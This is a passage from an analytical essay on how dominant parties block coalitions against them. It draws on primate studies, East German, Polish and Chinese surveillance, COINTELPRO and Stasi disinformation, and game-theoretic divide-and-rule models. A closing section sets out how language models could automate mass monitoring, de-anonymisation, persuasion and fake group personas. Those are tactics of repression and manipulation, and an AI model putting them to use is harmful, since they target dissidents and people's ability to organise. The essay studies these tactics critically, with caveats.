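None of the proposals about language fits Wrangham's theory well. If Dediu and colleagues are right, Neanderthals may have spoken languages as complex as ours and could presumably have plotted against bullies too. If Chomsky is right, language came more than 200,000 years too late to start self-domestication. Wrangham's theory requires language to have improved before about 315,000 years ago in our lineage but not in Neanderthals. This is possible because the two lineages had separated between 700,000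 and 400,000 years ago, but no direct evidence supports it.

Artefacts are a poor guide to who could talk. Stibbard-Hawkes (2025), in *Hominin cognition*, reports that three modern African forager groups would leave archaeologists little trace of symbolic behaviour, although they are as capable of language as anyone else. Some commentators on his work defended drawing conclusions from missing evidence. Still, the scarcity of symbolic objects at a Neanderthal site is weak evidence that its inhabitants could not talk about a bully.

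### Small gains that reinforce each other

Many researchers, including Wrangham, accept that language and tolerance increased together once the process had started. People who fight less can spend more time together, and their children hear more speech. As their language improves, a victim can describe an attack to people who didn't see it, and the group becomes better at restraining attackers. With fewer violent people around, conversation becomes even easier. Benítez-Burraco likewise describes a gradual process in which social life, language and cognition influence each other.

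Suppose that in such a loop, each unit of improvement in language produces *a* units of tolerance, and each unit of tolerance produces *b* further units of language. After one round, one unit of language has produced *ab* more. If *ab* is 0.5, the gains of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on never add up to more than 2. If *ab* is greater than 1, each gain is larger than the last until something else limits the process. The value of *ab* is the same whether language or tolerance improved first.

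The loop therefore makes the question of order less important, but a theory still has to explain why the loop was strong enough to keep going only in *Homo sapiens*. Neanderthals presumably had some tolerance and some way of communicating, and bonobos have both today. Benítez-Burraco, Clay and Kempe (2020), in *Self-Domestication and Human Evolution*, call for better models of how such loops work. Without estimates of how strongly each change affected the other, the claim that they reinforced each other is compatible with almost any history.

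### If coalitions came first

Evidence from bonobos makes it likely that some coalitions against aggressive males preceded language. If so, talk made such coalitions more effective but was not a precondition for them. A dominant party who prevented people from talking would still face older forms of resistance, such as a crowd gathering when someone screams. These depend on people noticing the same provocation at the same time, so he would be safer if he harmed people one by one and out of sight.

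Wrangham's argument that planned killing required language does not depend on his chronology. Even if people had formed coalitions for a million years before anyone spoke, they would still have needed some form of language to arrange an ambush. And if language did come first, that would not prove that people still need it for every coalition. On his theory, people have since become, over thousands of generations, more tolerant of each other and more willing to punish those who break the group's rules, so they may now unite against a bully with much less discussion than their ancestors needed.

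## Monitoring and predicting the weaker parties' communications

A dominant party can notice that people are becoming allies without understanding what they say. Some animals similarly watch who is grooming or preening whom, and sometimes they interrupt.

### Animals that interrupt other animals' alliances

Primates that groom each other may later support each other in fights, so two animals grooming can be a threat to a third. Mielke, Samuni and colleagues (2017), in *Bystanders intervene to impede grooming in Western chimpanzees and sooty mangabeys*, studied when bystanders intervene in grooming. They watched two chimpanzee communities and one group of sooty mangabeys, a species of monkey, in Taï National Park in Côte d'Ivoire. They compared 550 occasions when a bystander intervened with 20,656 when one was present but did not.

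Bystanders of both species intervened more often when the lower-ranking groomer was close to them in rank and might overtake them with a powerful friend's help. They also intervened more when they had a strong relationship with either groomer, and when the two groomers did not yet have a strong relationship with each other. When the interveners began grooming, they favoured neither the higher-ranking animal nor the one with which they had the stronger relationship. Mielke and colleagues conclude that the interveners were mainly trying to obstruct the pair, since an animal looking for a good partner should have been more selective.

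High-ranking mangabeys intervened in grooming pairs more often than low-ranking ones, and succeeded more often. In 96 of 115 cases, the original pair stopped grooming. Chimpanzees rarely split a pair up. In 365 of 400 cases the bystander joined in, so that three animals groomed together, and low-ranking chimpanzees did this at least as often as high-ranking ones. But joining may also weaken an alliance, because the original pair get less time alone. A bully who sits at his neighbours' fire every evening also reduces their time alone, whether or not he listens to what they say.

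Ravens also seem to choose when to interrupt other ravens' bonding. Massen, Szipl and colleagues (2014) studied these interruptions in *Ravens Intervene in Others' Bonding Attempts*. According to the review *What constitutes "social complexity" and "social intelligence" in birds?*, ravens that already have a strong bond target pairs that are still forming one and ignore pairs with no relationship. Massen says in the University of Vienna's *Divide and Rule* that they also leave established alliances alone, when it is too late to stop them. A new pair does not yet threaten the birds that interrupt it, so they seem to be responding to the threat it could become. However, Discover's *Powerful Ravens Sabotage Others' Relationships* reported at the time that Massen was still gathering data on whether the interruptions stop pairs from forming.

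These animals' behaviour makes it plausible that a dominant party could obstruct a coalition just by knowing who meets whom, and that he would do best to act early. However, nobody has shown that the animals foresee a rebellion.

### Catching organizers and deterring everyone else

Among people, monitoring can protect a dominant party by helping him catch organizers before they have enough allies to act against him, and by deterring people who expect to be caught from organizing at all.

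Suppose an organizer must approach four people, and the dominant party detects each approach independently with probability d. Her plan stays secret only if he misses all four approaches, which has a probability of (1 − d)⁴. The last column of the table is for ten organizers who each try this separately:

| Chance of detecting each approach (d) | Chance that one organizer's plan stays secret | Chance that at least one of ten plans stays secret |
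|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.81 | Over 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.48 |

A ruler who detects half of all approaches will catch a particular organizer 94% of the time. But if ten people try to organize, he still has almost an even chance of missing at least one. A bully in a small camp may face only one or two potential organizers, so he can manage with much poorer information than the ruler of a large country.

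The organizer's chance of avoiding detection depends on the assumption of independence. If she talks to all four people together in a room with a hidden microphone, the ruler hears everything or nothing, so her chance is 1 − d instead of (1 − d)⁴. With d at 0.3, it rises from 0.24 to 0.7. But if the ruler hears the meeting, he learns everyone's name at once.

Monitoring can deter people well before it is good enough to catch most of them. In the camp of nine, people had reason to join an attack only if its chance of success was above 0.75. If an organizer applies the same standard, and her plan always works if it stays secret, she will go ahead only if d is below about 0.07. With d at that level, the ruler would catch only a quarter of organizers who ignored the risk, but none will try if they all apply this standard.

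Whether she is deterred depends on what she believes d to be, so a ruler with a reputation for hearing everything may silence people he could not have caught. Hiding his microphones helps him catch organizers, because people keep talking. Letting people know that he listens helps him deter organizers, but he may then hear only what people think is safe to say.

### Informers in East Germany

The Ministry for State Security of the German Democratic Republic, known as the Stasi, relied heavily on unofficial informers, ordinary citizens who kept their jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. In the 1980s they made up about 1% of the population.

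At that share, informers would catch few organizers if the two met only by chance. Someone who approached four random people would have a 96% chance of avoiding informers. But informers also reported on people who had never tried to recruit them. If someone has 50 acquaintances, and each independently has a 1% chance of being an informer, the chance that at least one of them reports to the Stasi is about 40%. That person can't tell which acquaintances might be informers, and so has some reason to be careful with all 50.

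Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, tested whether this suspicion outlived the regime by comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. Each Stasi district office chose its own surveillance strategy, while the central government made nearly all other decisions, so these counties could have very different numbers of informers although they were otherwise governed alike. A simple comparison of places with many and few informers could have been misleading, because the Stasi may have recruited more people where it already expected trouble. To isolate the part of the difference that came from the district's strategy, they used the average density of informers elsewhere in each county's district.

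The 2019 working-paper version reports results in standard deviations, which measure how widely a quantity varies. An increase of one standard deviation in the density of informers, equal to more than a third of the average density, lowered people's trust in strangers after reunification by 0.1 standard deviations. It also reduced their interest in politics and their inclination to vote, and lowered their monthly income by 84 euros.

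A tenth of a standard deviation is a modest effect on any one person, though it persisted after the Stasi was dissolved. The researchers compared places with more and fewer informers, so they could not measure any suspicion that the Stasi created equally everywhere. Some of the distrust may also have arisen later, when people found out who had informed on them.

The study measured trust and political participation, not how many plots the Stasi prevented. The Stasi's surveillance network was among the densest ever, yet dissent grew through the 1980s and the regime fell in 1989. People who distrust strangers may find it harder to start a conspiracy, but East Germans did not need one to hold mass protests.

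### Open protest in Poland

In communist Poland, places with more secret police had more protests. In *Does State Repression Spark Protests?* (2022, corrected in 2024), Hager and Krakowski studied the 297 municipalities of Upper Silesia, an industrial region in the south. They measured surveillance by the number of secret police officers in each municipality, because the officers recruited and supervised the informers. They measured protest by counting strikes linked to the trade union Solidarność, of which there were 276 between 1980 and 1986. To measure resistance by individuals, they looked at the unpaid Saturday work that the state demanded, which was voluntary only in name, and treated low output on those days between 1975 and 1979 as sabotage.

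Each additional officer was associated with 0.16 standard deviations more protest, after the researchers controlled for lasting differences between municipalities and for events that affected the whole region in a given year. Each additional officer was also associated with 0.07 standard deviations less sabotage, but the sabotage records were too sparse to control for lasting differences between municipalities.

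The regime may have sent officers to places where it expected protests, so the researchers looked for a cause of surveillance unrelated to unrest. From 1946 the secret police had pressured Catholic priests to spy on their parishioners, and those who gave in helped recruit more informers. The Church, which opposed the regime, decided where priests served, mostly by filling vacancies. If chance largely determined which municipalities had a priest the police could corrupt, the researchers could use the differences in surveillance that these priests caused to estimate how surveillance affected protest.

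The 2024 correction weakened this part of the argument. In their analysis with control variables, Hager and Krakowski had included the controls in only the first of two stages. Once they included them in both, the estimated effect of an additional officer on protest fell from 0.154 standard deviations to 0.038, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimated reduction in sabotage grew from 0.128 to 0.171. They point out that the corrected analysis has few observations and is only one of several pieces of evidence. The association between surveillance and protest remains, but it is now much less clear that surveillance caused the protests.

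The researchers proposed two reasons why it might have done so. One is anger, the emotion most closely linked to surveillance in the 62 dissident testimonies they analysed. This is weak evidence about the whole population, because people frightened into giving up politics are less likely to leave testimonies as dissidents. One of the sources mentions a man who stopped working for the union completely after his first encounters with the secret police.

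The other reason is that informers gave people a motive to prove that they were not informers. In 1977 Kazimierz Świtoń joined a Catholic society in Katowice without knowing that an opposition group met there. The group suspected him of spying and asked him to take part in a public hunger strike. He agreed, and they let him in. A hunger strike works like the signal in Boyd and his colleagues' model, because someone who isn't committed to the cause has little reason to go through with it. Because the strike was public, a person who proved his loyalty by joining it also encouraged others.

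Students in Katowice went further and displayed their names on notice boards. One recalled thinking that it would be hard to conspire against people who spoke out in public. With the group's membership public, informers had little to reveal, and in reports from the time the secret police acknowledged that informers at the university had become less useful and were filing fewer denunciations.

The fall in sabotage is harder to explain. The researchers think protest organizers discouraged it so that the regime would have no excuse for violence. Solidarność cannot have caused the fall, because it was founded in 1980 and the sabotage records end in 1979, but earlier strikers had enforced similar rules. The simpler explanation is that people were afraid to shirk when an informer might be working beside them. However, surveillance was associated with less sabotage even in municipalities where officers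 had no instructions to look for it. Either way, the Polish figures fit the idea that monitoring works better against what people do secretly than against what they are willing to do openly.

### Censorship and facial recognition in China

A ruler who can read what people write still has to decide which messages are dangerous. King, Pan and Roberts (2013) inferred how Chinese censors decide this in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression*. They collected millions of social media posts from nearly 1,400 services before the censors could act, so they could see which posts later disappeared.

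The censors concentrated on bursts of posts about events that might bring people together. They were no more likely to remove posts that criticised the state, its leaders or its policies, even harshly, than other posts. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* gives the example of the artist Ai Weiwei, whose arrest in April 2011 was followed by a surge in posts about him and in censorship. King attributes the increased censorship to the potential for protests.

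According to a summary of the study by Lantern, censorship rose by an average of 27 percentage points during bursts of posts about collective action, but fell by 1 point during bursts about policy and 4 points during bursts about other news. The censors removed about 80% of posts about collective action, whether the writer supported the state or attacked it, and about 10% of posts on other topics. Readers can still learn from a post supporting the government that an event is happening and that many people are paying attention to it.

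*Dilemma of Criticism* contrasts this explanation of the censors' aims with other researchers' view that the Communist Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. The two explanations are hard to separate when the same event fits both. Even when censors leave a post up, the police may use it to identify the writer, so the study cannot show that criticism was safe.

If King and his colleagues are right, the censors distinguish complaints from joint action, much like the distinction between gossip and joint action in a camp. A ruler may want to hear complaints, which can alert him to a corrupt official before people turn against the whole government. He most needs to stop people from finding out that others are ready to act at the same time.

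Police can use facial recognition to track people's movements, in addition to monitoring their messages. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether facial recognition reduces unrest in China. They used records of 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly three million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. Local police bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after unrest. Simply comparing unrest in places with more and less AI would therefore be misleading, since the places with the most AI would often be those where people were most restless.

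The researchers addressed this problem by using the weather, which can make a protest more or less likely on a given day. They calculated which local conditions tended to go with unrest, taking into account whether people were protesting elsewhere in China. Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest where the police had already bought more AI. An increase of one standard deviation in police AI reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter. The same increase in AI together with high-resolution cameras reduced it by about half.

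AI bought by other branches of local government made no detectable difference to unrest, which suggests that the result does not just reflect officials who like new technology. Cameras without the AI did not reduce unrest either. Footage is of little use to the police if nobody can go through it, and the same is true of recorded conversations if there are too many to listen to.

Nobody controls the weather, but the police chose where to install AI and may have introduced other measures there at the same time. The study counts incidents of unrest and does not show whether the police caught organizers or scared people off. Beraja and colleagues also suggest that AI and autocracy may go on strengthening each other, because police contracts led firms to develop more software. This is a forecast, unlike the reduced effect of the weather, which they measured. They do not claim that China's political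 stability rests mainly on AI.

### Why the results differ

These studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because they measured different things. The East German study measured whether people trusted each other later, the Polish one whether they went on strike, and the Chinese ones which posts disappeared and how often unrest broke out. A state could make people suspicious of strangers and still provoke them to strike with colleagues they had come to trust.

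Monitoring may also provoke less resistance if people don't notice it. Hager and Krakowski concluded from their interviews that surveillance provokes resistance when it is fairly open, touches every part of life and has no end in sight. Polish agents tried to hide but did it badly, so people could get angry about them or try to prove that they weren't working for them. A face-recognition system doesn't need agents to follow people home, and it doesn't leave people wondering which colleague is the informer.

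The state must also be able to act on what it learns. In 1981 about 26% of Upper Silesians belonged to Solidarność. However many of them the secret police identified, they could not arrest a quarter of the region. The organizer in the earlier calculation, who still has to find her first four partners, is much more vulnerable. If the ravens really do prevent alliances by interrupting them early, they exploit the same weakness. Monitoring therefore probably protects a ruler most before his opponents know how many of them there are. After that, he can do little with new reports of discontent.

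### Predicting who will organize

The ruler could act even earlier if he could predict who will become an organizer. Beraja and colleagues list such prediction among the reasons autocrats value AI, which can track people, identify those more likely to take part in unrest, and help target rewards and punishments.

Organizers are rare, so even a very accurate test will mostly flag other people. Suppose a population of a million includes 100 future organizers, and a test catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The test produces 99 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one in a hundred of the people it flags are future organizers. Statisticians call this a base-rate problem because the result depends on how common organizers are in the population.

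The ruler can shorten the list by testing the same people again. The table shows what happens if each further test is equally accurate and its mistakes have nothing to do with those of the earlier ones:

| People still on the list | Future organizers | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 100 | 999,900 |
| After one test | 99 | 9,999 |
| After two tests | 98 | 100 |
| After three tests | 97 | 1 |

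Three tests would solve the problem almost completely, but only if their mistakes are independent. Suppose the first test flags an innocent woman because she writes bitter messages about the ruler. A second program that reads the same messages will probably flag her too. If it repeats half of the first program's mistakes, about 5,000 innocent people remain on the list with the 98 organizers. A test that uses different evidence, such as whom each suspect has been meeting, would help the ruler more.

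Collecting that evidence used to take a lot of labor. If an investigator spends 20 hours on each of the 10,098 people flagged by the first test, the whole list takes about 202,000 hours, or a year's work for about a hundred investigators. Automation could greatly reduce that labor, but it would remove the false flags only if each check found something the first test had missed. Some people may not have formed an intention yet, which would leave no trace of one to find.

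### When a ruler can live with false flags

A ruler may not care that most of the people on his list are innocent. He could imprison all 10,098, about 1% of the population, and be rid of 99 organizers. People would still have a strong reason not to organize, because an organizer would have a 99% chance of going to prison and an innocent person a 1% chance. If the test wrongly flagged 30% of innocent people, obedience would protect them much less, and he would have to imprison about 300,000 of them. Their relatives and friends would then have a grievance they might not have had before.

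False alarms are easier to tolerate when the response is mild. The ruler could move a worker to another shift, turn down a request for a meeting or keep two people from sharing an office. The innocent people affected may never find out why, or even that anything has happened. Similarly, the chimpanzees that joined other animals' grooming sessions did not have to be sure that an alliance was forming, because interfering took little effort.

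He can also do a lot of damage to the organizers' plans with a test that misses most of them. Suppose a stricter test finds only 30 of the 100 organizers but wrongly flags only one innocent person in 10,000. The list then contains 30 organizers and 100 others, which a small police force can investigate. If the organizers work in groups of five and the test catches each independently, only about 17% of the groups (0.7⁵) will lose nobody. A group that loses one member may fall short of its quorum, and the police may persuade that member to name the other four.

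Sometimes the ruler doesn't need to predict what individuals will do. Beraja and colleagues predicted unrest from local weather and from protests elsewhere in the country. A ruler who made similar forecasts would have some idea of when people might gather, and could send police to the right town on the right day without knowing who would lead the protest or accusing anyone beforehand.

Acting on predictions makes them harder to check. If the police detain everyone flagged as a likely organizer, they never see which of those people would have done nothing. A quiet year could mean that they stopped a hundred organizers or that there were none to stop, and officials who want to look successful have a reason to prefer the first explanation. The ruler could find out by leaving some flagged people alone and watching them, but one of them might then succeed in organizing against him.

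A camp bully hardly has this problem. If 5 of his 30 neighbours are plotting, even a crude guess that flags 80% of the plotters and 20% of the others gives him a list of four plotters and five innocent people. He can watch all nine, or pick a fight with each of them. The rarity of organizers protects them much better in a large population than in a small group, where everyone who resents the dominant party is already a plausible suspect.

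### What language models could add

Surveillance has long been limited by the number of people needed to listen. A language model, an AI program trained on large amounts of text to produce and interpret language, could remove that limit. Suppose each of a million people sends 50 messages a day, and a clerk needs ten seconds to read one. Reading them all would take about 17,000 clerks working eight-hour days, or 1.7% of the population, a larger share than the Stasi's informers made up in East Germany. Using a program instead would also remove the risk that clerks might warn friends among the people they watched.

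A dominant party that read every message could still miss some plans. In the calculation with four approaches, d would become high only for conversations that people hold through a device and in words that reveal their purpose. Two people who know each other well can arrange a lot in short, ambiguous phrases, or on a walk without their phones. A model could still detect that they had suddenly started to meet, which is roughly what the ravens notice.

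Such a program might also infer traits from ordinary messages, such as who is bold, resentful or widely trusted. A ruler could use this information to try to keep the boldest people apart, since in Chwe's model their placement in a network can decide whether anyone else joins them. These inferences have the same base-rate problem as any other test, because many bold and resentful people never organize anything.

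People who write under a pseudonym might lose some of their protection if a program could recognise their style or piece together details about their lives. Identifying them becomes much harder as the number of possible writers grows. If a program compares an anonymous appeal with writing samples from a million people and wrongly accepts one candidate in 100,000, it will return about ten wrong names, even if it always accepts the real author too. With only a thousand candidates, it would usually return just the right name. A high score on a test with few writers therefore does not show that the program could find one person in a whole country, although the police might already know enough to narrow the search.

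A ruler might also use a model to simulate particular people and predict how they would respond to a tax, an arrest or a call to protest. The model could be accurate about each person's opinions and still be wrong about what they do together. In the camp of nine, a slight change in what people expected of each other decided whether everyone acted or nobody did. The model would need accurate information about those expectations, which can change in a single conversation.

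Hager and Krakowski speculate that digital surveillance is less likely than the Polish kind to provoke resistance, because people notice it less, can avoid it by staying offline, and do not have to suspect their friends of being informers. Staying offline is harder where people need a phone to work, travel or pay for things. Automated monitoring would still be especially useful to a ruler if people notice it less and do not suspect their friends, since he could detect more of what they say while giving them less cause to be angry or to prove their loyalty in public. But if they do not know that he is listening, he cannot count on fear to keep them quiet and has to catch the organizers himself.

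## Manipulating what the weaker parties believe about each other

A dominant party who cannot catch every organizer may still keep people from joining an attack by changing what they expect of each other. In the camp of nine, each person joins only if she thinks the chance of reaching the quorum of five is above 0.75. If a rumour makes her think that each neighbour will join with probability 0.5 instead of 0.6, that chance falls from 0.83 to 0.64. She then stays at home, even though she hates the bully as much as before.

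Discouraging one person is not enough, because the other eight would still attack and win. The bully has to keep five of the nine at home, but he can do this by slandering only two. Suppose people still expect most neighbours to join with probability 0.6, but expect the two he has slandered to join with probability only 0.3. The other seven now put their chance of winning at 0.70 and stay at home. The two victims each know that the rumour about themselves is false, so each puts the chance at 0.77 and still attacks. Unless they realise how the others have reacted, the two will attack without them.

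Jealous neighbours can do the same damage with false gossip, without meaning to protect anyone. A dominant party can do it deliberately and target the people the others rely on most.

### Turning a group against its organizer

The Stasi used informers to watch opposition groups and also to break them up, which it called Zersetzung ("decomposition" or "corrosion"). In a directive of January 1976, it told officers to ruin targets' reputations by mixing verifiable facts with false claims that were plausible and hard to refute. It also told them to arrange failures in the targets' careers and to stir up suspicion and rivalry within groups, for instance with anonymous letters. East Germany cared about its international standing by then, and these methods attracted less attention than arrests.

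Mixing true claims with false ones works well against people who check what they hear. Someone who hears that an organizer drinks, has lost his job and has been meeting a policeman can easily confirm the first two claims, and may then believe the third.

From 1956 to 1971, the FBI ran secret programmes called COINTELPRO against the US Communist Party and, later, civil rights organisations, Black nationalists, the Ku Klux Klan and opponents of the Vietnam War. One method was to make a loyal member look like an informer. In 1964 agents forged an informer's report in the handwriting of William Albertson, a Communist Party official in New York, and planted it where the party would find it. The party expelled him. He denied the charge for the rest of his life, but this was weak evidence of his innocence because a real informer would have denied it too.

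Albertson's case shows that a forgery can remove an organizer, but the effect of either campaign on the opposition as a whole is much harder to judge. The American Communist Party lost most of its members in the late 1950s. However, COINTELPRO began in the same year that Khrushchev denounced Stalin and Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising, and both events drove members away. FBI field offices also reported on their own successes, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. In East Germany, the Initiative for Peace and Human Rights, an opposition group founded in the mid-1980s, survived Zersetzung and took part in the politics of 1989. Lichter and colleagues found lasting distrust where there were more informers, but it could have come from these campaigns or from ordinary spying.

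A group can partly protect itself without deciding whether an accusation is true. It can keep the accused person as a member but stop telling him times and places, which limits the harm whether or not the accusation is true. He can also take a public risk to prove his loyalty, as Kazimierz Świtoń did with his hunger strike in Poland, although the police may let a real informer take the same risk.

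### Forged letters and false friends

In 1970 Eldridge Cleaver, a leader of the Black Panther Party, was in exile in Algeria, while its co-founder Huey Newton was in California. The FBI sent letters to both sides, anonymously or under false names, to convince each man that the other was working against him. Because of the distance, the two could not easily meet to compare what they had received. They broke with each other publicly in February 1971, though they already disagreed about armed struggle, so the letters may only have hastened the split. A Senate committee chaired by Frank Church later published records of the operation.

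Two people in the same camp could expose such a forgery in a few minutes if they were willing to ask each other about it. A good forger therefore picks a subject that people are reluctant to raise, such as an affair or a theft. It also helps him if asking is dangerous. A woman who reads in a note that her friend has told the bully everything cannot safely ask the friend, because if the note is true, the friend will learn that she knows.

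Someone who poses as a member can do more than a forger, because the others confide in him and ask for his opinion. He may tell them that everyone is losing confidence. He can also make them too confident. Suppose people in the camp think each neighbour has a 50% chance of joining, so they all stay at home. An impostor then assures two of them that the rest have agreed to attack. Only those two turn up, the bully learns who his enemies are, and the next genuine promise will be harder to believe.

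However, an impostor has to be useful to the group to keep its trust. Ibrahim Böhme, a Stasi informer, also helped to organize the East German opposition. He helped to found a new Social Democratic Party in October 1989 and led it into the free election of March 1990.

### Paying one side to desert the other

If the bully in the camp bribes one neighbour and everybody hears about it, each of the others needs at least four of the other seven to join. If each of those seven joins with probability 0.6, the chance that enough will join is 0.71, which is too low for anyone to attack. If he bribes her secretly, the others' expectations stay the same, and all eight attack without her. A secret bribe may get him a warning, but it won't deter the others. A false rumour of a bribe deters them as well as a known bribe does, and he doesn't have to pay anyone.

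Even without the rumour, a ruler may not have to pay anyone. *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier, 2004) models a country where two groups have to cooperate to depose a ruler who is robbing both. If one group proposes a revolt, he can tax that group punitively and offer the proceeds to the other group to stay out. The first group foresees this and never proposes a revolt, so the ruler goes on taxing both groups without having to make the payment.

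A simplified example shows when the threat works. The ruler takes 4 from each group every year and could take at most 6. If group A proposes a revolt, he takes 6 from A, gives it all to group B, and excuses B from its payment of 4. B is 10 better off that year but pays 4 again the next year. If B joins the revolt, it saves 4 every year.

| How far ahead B looks | Gain from joining the revolt | Gain from deserting A | Gain from deserting if the ruler also has 5 from oil |
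|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| 2 years | 8 | 10 | 15 |
| 3 years | 12 | 10 | 15 |
| 4 years | 16 | 10 | 15 |

Without the oil money, B deserts if it looks no more than two years ahead, but the money makes it desert even if it looks three years ahead. Acemoglu and colleagues similarly find that divide-and-rule is more likely to succeed when the ruler has income from natural resources or foreign aid and when the groups are short-sighted. Low productivity and inequality between the groups also help the ruler.

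One historical case is Zaire under Mobutu Sese Seko, who both paid and threatened people. Nguza Karl-i-Bond was sentenced to death for treason in 1977 and became prime minister three years later. He then denounced Mobutu from exile before returning to serve him again.

Group A could try to outbid the ruler. If B looks two years ahead, A needs to promise B slightly more than 1 a year, out of what A will save once the ruler is gone. But B has to trust A to keep that promise, so a ruler who has made the groups suspicious of each other can deter them more cheaply. The ruler also needs to hear of A's proposal before B answers, because he has no time to make an offer if the groups can agree privately and act at once.

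### Making the ruler look stronger than he is

People may also stay at home because they think the ruler is too strong for them. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond, 2013) models an uprising that succeeds if enough citizens take part, where a stronger regime can withstand more of them. Citizens have imperfect information about the regime's strength. The regime can pay for propaganda that makes it look stronger, but citizens know this and allow for it.

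Propaganda can work even on people who know about it. Suppose that a third of rulers are too weak even to make themselves look strong. Another third are fragile and would fall to an uprising, but can use propaganda to look strong. The last third look strong and would survive an uprising. Citizens who see a ruler who looks strong know that he is equally likely to be fragile or strong, so an uprising would have only a 0.5 chance of success even if everybody joined. If the citizens, like the people in the camp, need a chance above 0.75, they stay at home, and a fragile ruler survives without misleading anyone about the odds.

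The bluff works only if enough rulers really are strong. If fragile rulers were four times as common as strong ones, an uprising that everyone joined would succeed with probability 0.8, and citizens could reasonably rise against a ruler who looked strong.

In Edmond's full model, the effect of better information depends on how citizens get it. If the number of sources stays the same but each becomes very precise, the regime is harder to overthrow, because it can distort what everyone sees in the same direction and few citizens will get a different impression by chance. If citizens gain more sources and the regime has to put effort into distorting each one, it becomes easier to overthrow, unless it can control many sources with little more effort than it needs to control a few. Automated propaganda might make that possible.

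A ruler may do even better by telling people different things. *Global Manipulation by Local Obfuscation* (2022) examines how a regime's defender would design the information people receive to keep them from coordinating an attack. The best design gives some people an accurate report of the regime's strength and others a slightly exaggerated one. Someone who gets the accurate report might be willing to attack, but has to worry that others got the exaggerated one and won't join. A public announcement works less well for the regime because everyone knows what everyone else has heard.

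This method should fail if people can compare their reports, so a ruler who uses it also has a reason to obstruct private conversation. It would also do little for a camp bully, because his neighbours have seen him fight and know roughly how many people it would take to stop him, and their uncertainty is mainly about each other.

### How well AI persuades

A language model could hold separate conversations with thousands of people and give each a reason to stay home. The best evidence on how well AI persuades comes from experiments on political opinions and donations, in which people talk to it one at a time.

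*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Kobi Hackenburg and others, which found that models persuaded people mainly by including more factual material in their replies. Model size and tailoring the message to the listener mattered much less. The study involved nearly 77,000 participants and 19 language models. Changing how the models were trained after their initial training made them up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive.

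*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with people who had good reason to try hard, in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something unrelated. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

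| Persuader | Change in agreement, compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI (first two experiments) | 13.9 |

The AI averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Length and speed therefore seem to explain most of its advantage. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims, which were about as persuasive as true ones.

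In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised donations by about 21 pence on average, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers. But among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

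It may matter little that the effect fades if a ruler only has to keep people at home on one day. In the camp, a shift of ten percentage points is enough to stop everyone from attacking, and the AI moved opinions by about that much. But a person's agreement with a policy is different from her estimate that a neighbour will risk a beating. She may know the neighbour very well, and can ask him. The participants in these experiments were talking to strangers, and nobody they trusted was there to contradict the AI.

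### Automated members of a group

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes how one operator could run thousands of artificial personas that keep persistent identities, coordinate with each other and adapt to people's replies. Such a swarm could make an opinion seem much more common than it is, or harass a dissident until she withdraws from public life. If a hundred fake members wrote in a protest group's forum that they were too frightened to come, a real member might reasonably lower her estimate of the turnout, not knowing that one operator controlled them all.

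These are warnings about what could happen. Schroeder and colleagues call the harms conditional, and note that Russia's human-run influence operation on Twitter in 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. About 70% of its content was seen by 1% of users. According to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), the components of such swarms are emerging, but nobody has yet proven that fully autonomous swarms are widely used.

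In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) had 905 people work by text chat in groups of three. Some groups were entirely human, while others included one or two undisclosed AI members instructed to be either supportive or contrarian. The groups talked for ten minutes about a survival problem, an ethical dilemma or a piece of creative writing. The researchers then measured psychological safety, which is roughly people's confidence that they can speak up in the group without suffering for it.

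Groups of two people and one contrarian AI scored 0.67 standard deviations lower on psychological safety than all-human groups, and 0.86 lower on quality of discussion. Both are large effects for ten minutes of conversation. A supportive AI improved the discussion without detectably changing psychological safety. The study had no comparison group with a contrarian human, so an argumentative person might have lowered both as much. Even then, a manipulator would have an advantage in using AI, because he could put one into every group.

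In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 786 participants did no better than chance at telling AI teammates from human ones. They identified AI teammates as AI 32% of the time, but also took 28% of their human teammates for AI. They relied on clues such as fast replies, which were only weakly related to who was human, although a computer could classify the same conversations very accurately. On a seven-point scale, they rated their trust in AI teammates at 5.22 and in human ones at 5.47. The two studies have nearly the same design and may share participants, so they should probably not count as independent evidence.

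*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring coordination. Groups of 24 played a game in which randomly paired players each described the same abstract shape and then saw each other's description. After 40 rounds, the researchers measured how similar everyone's descriptions had become.

| AI agents among the 24 members | Agreement, compared with an all-human group |
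|---|---|
| 3 | 8.0% higher |
| 8 | 23.1% lower |
| 12 | 14.5% lower |
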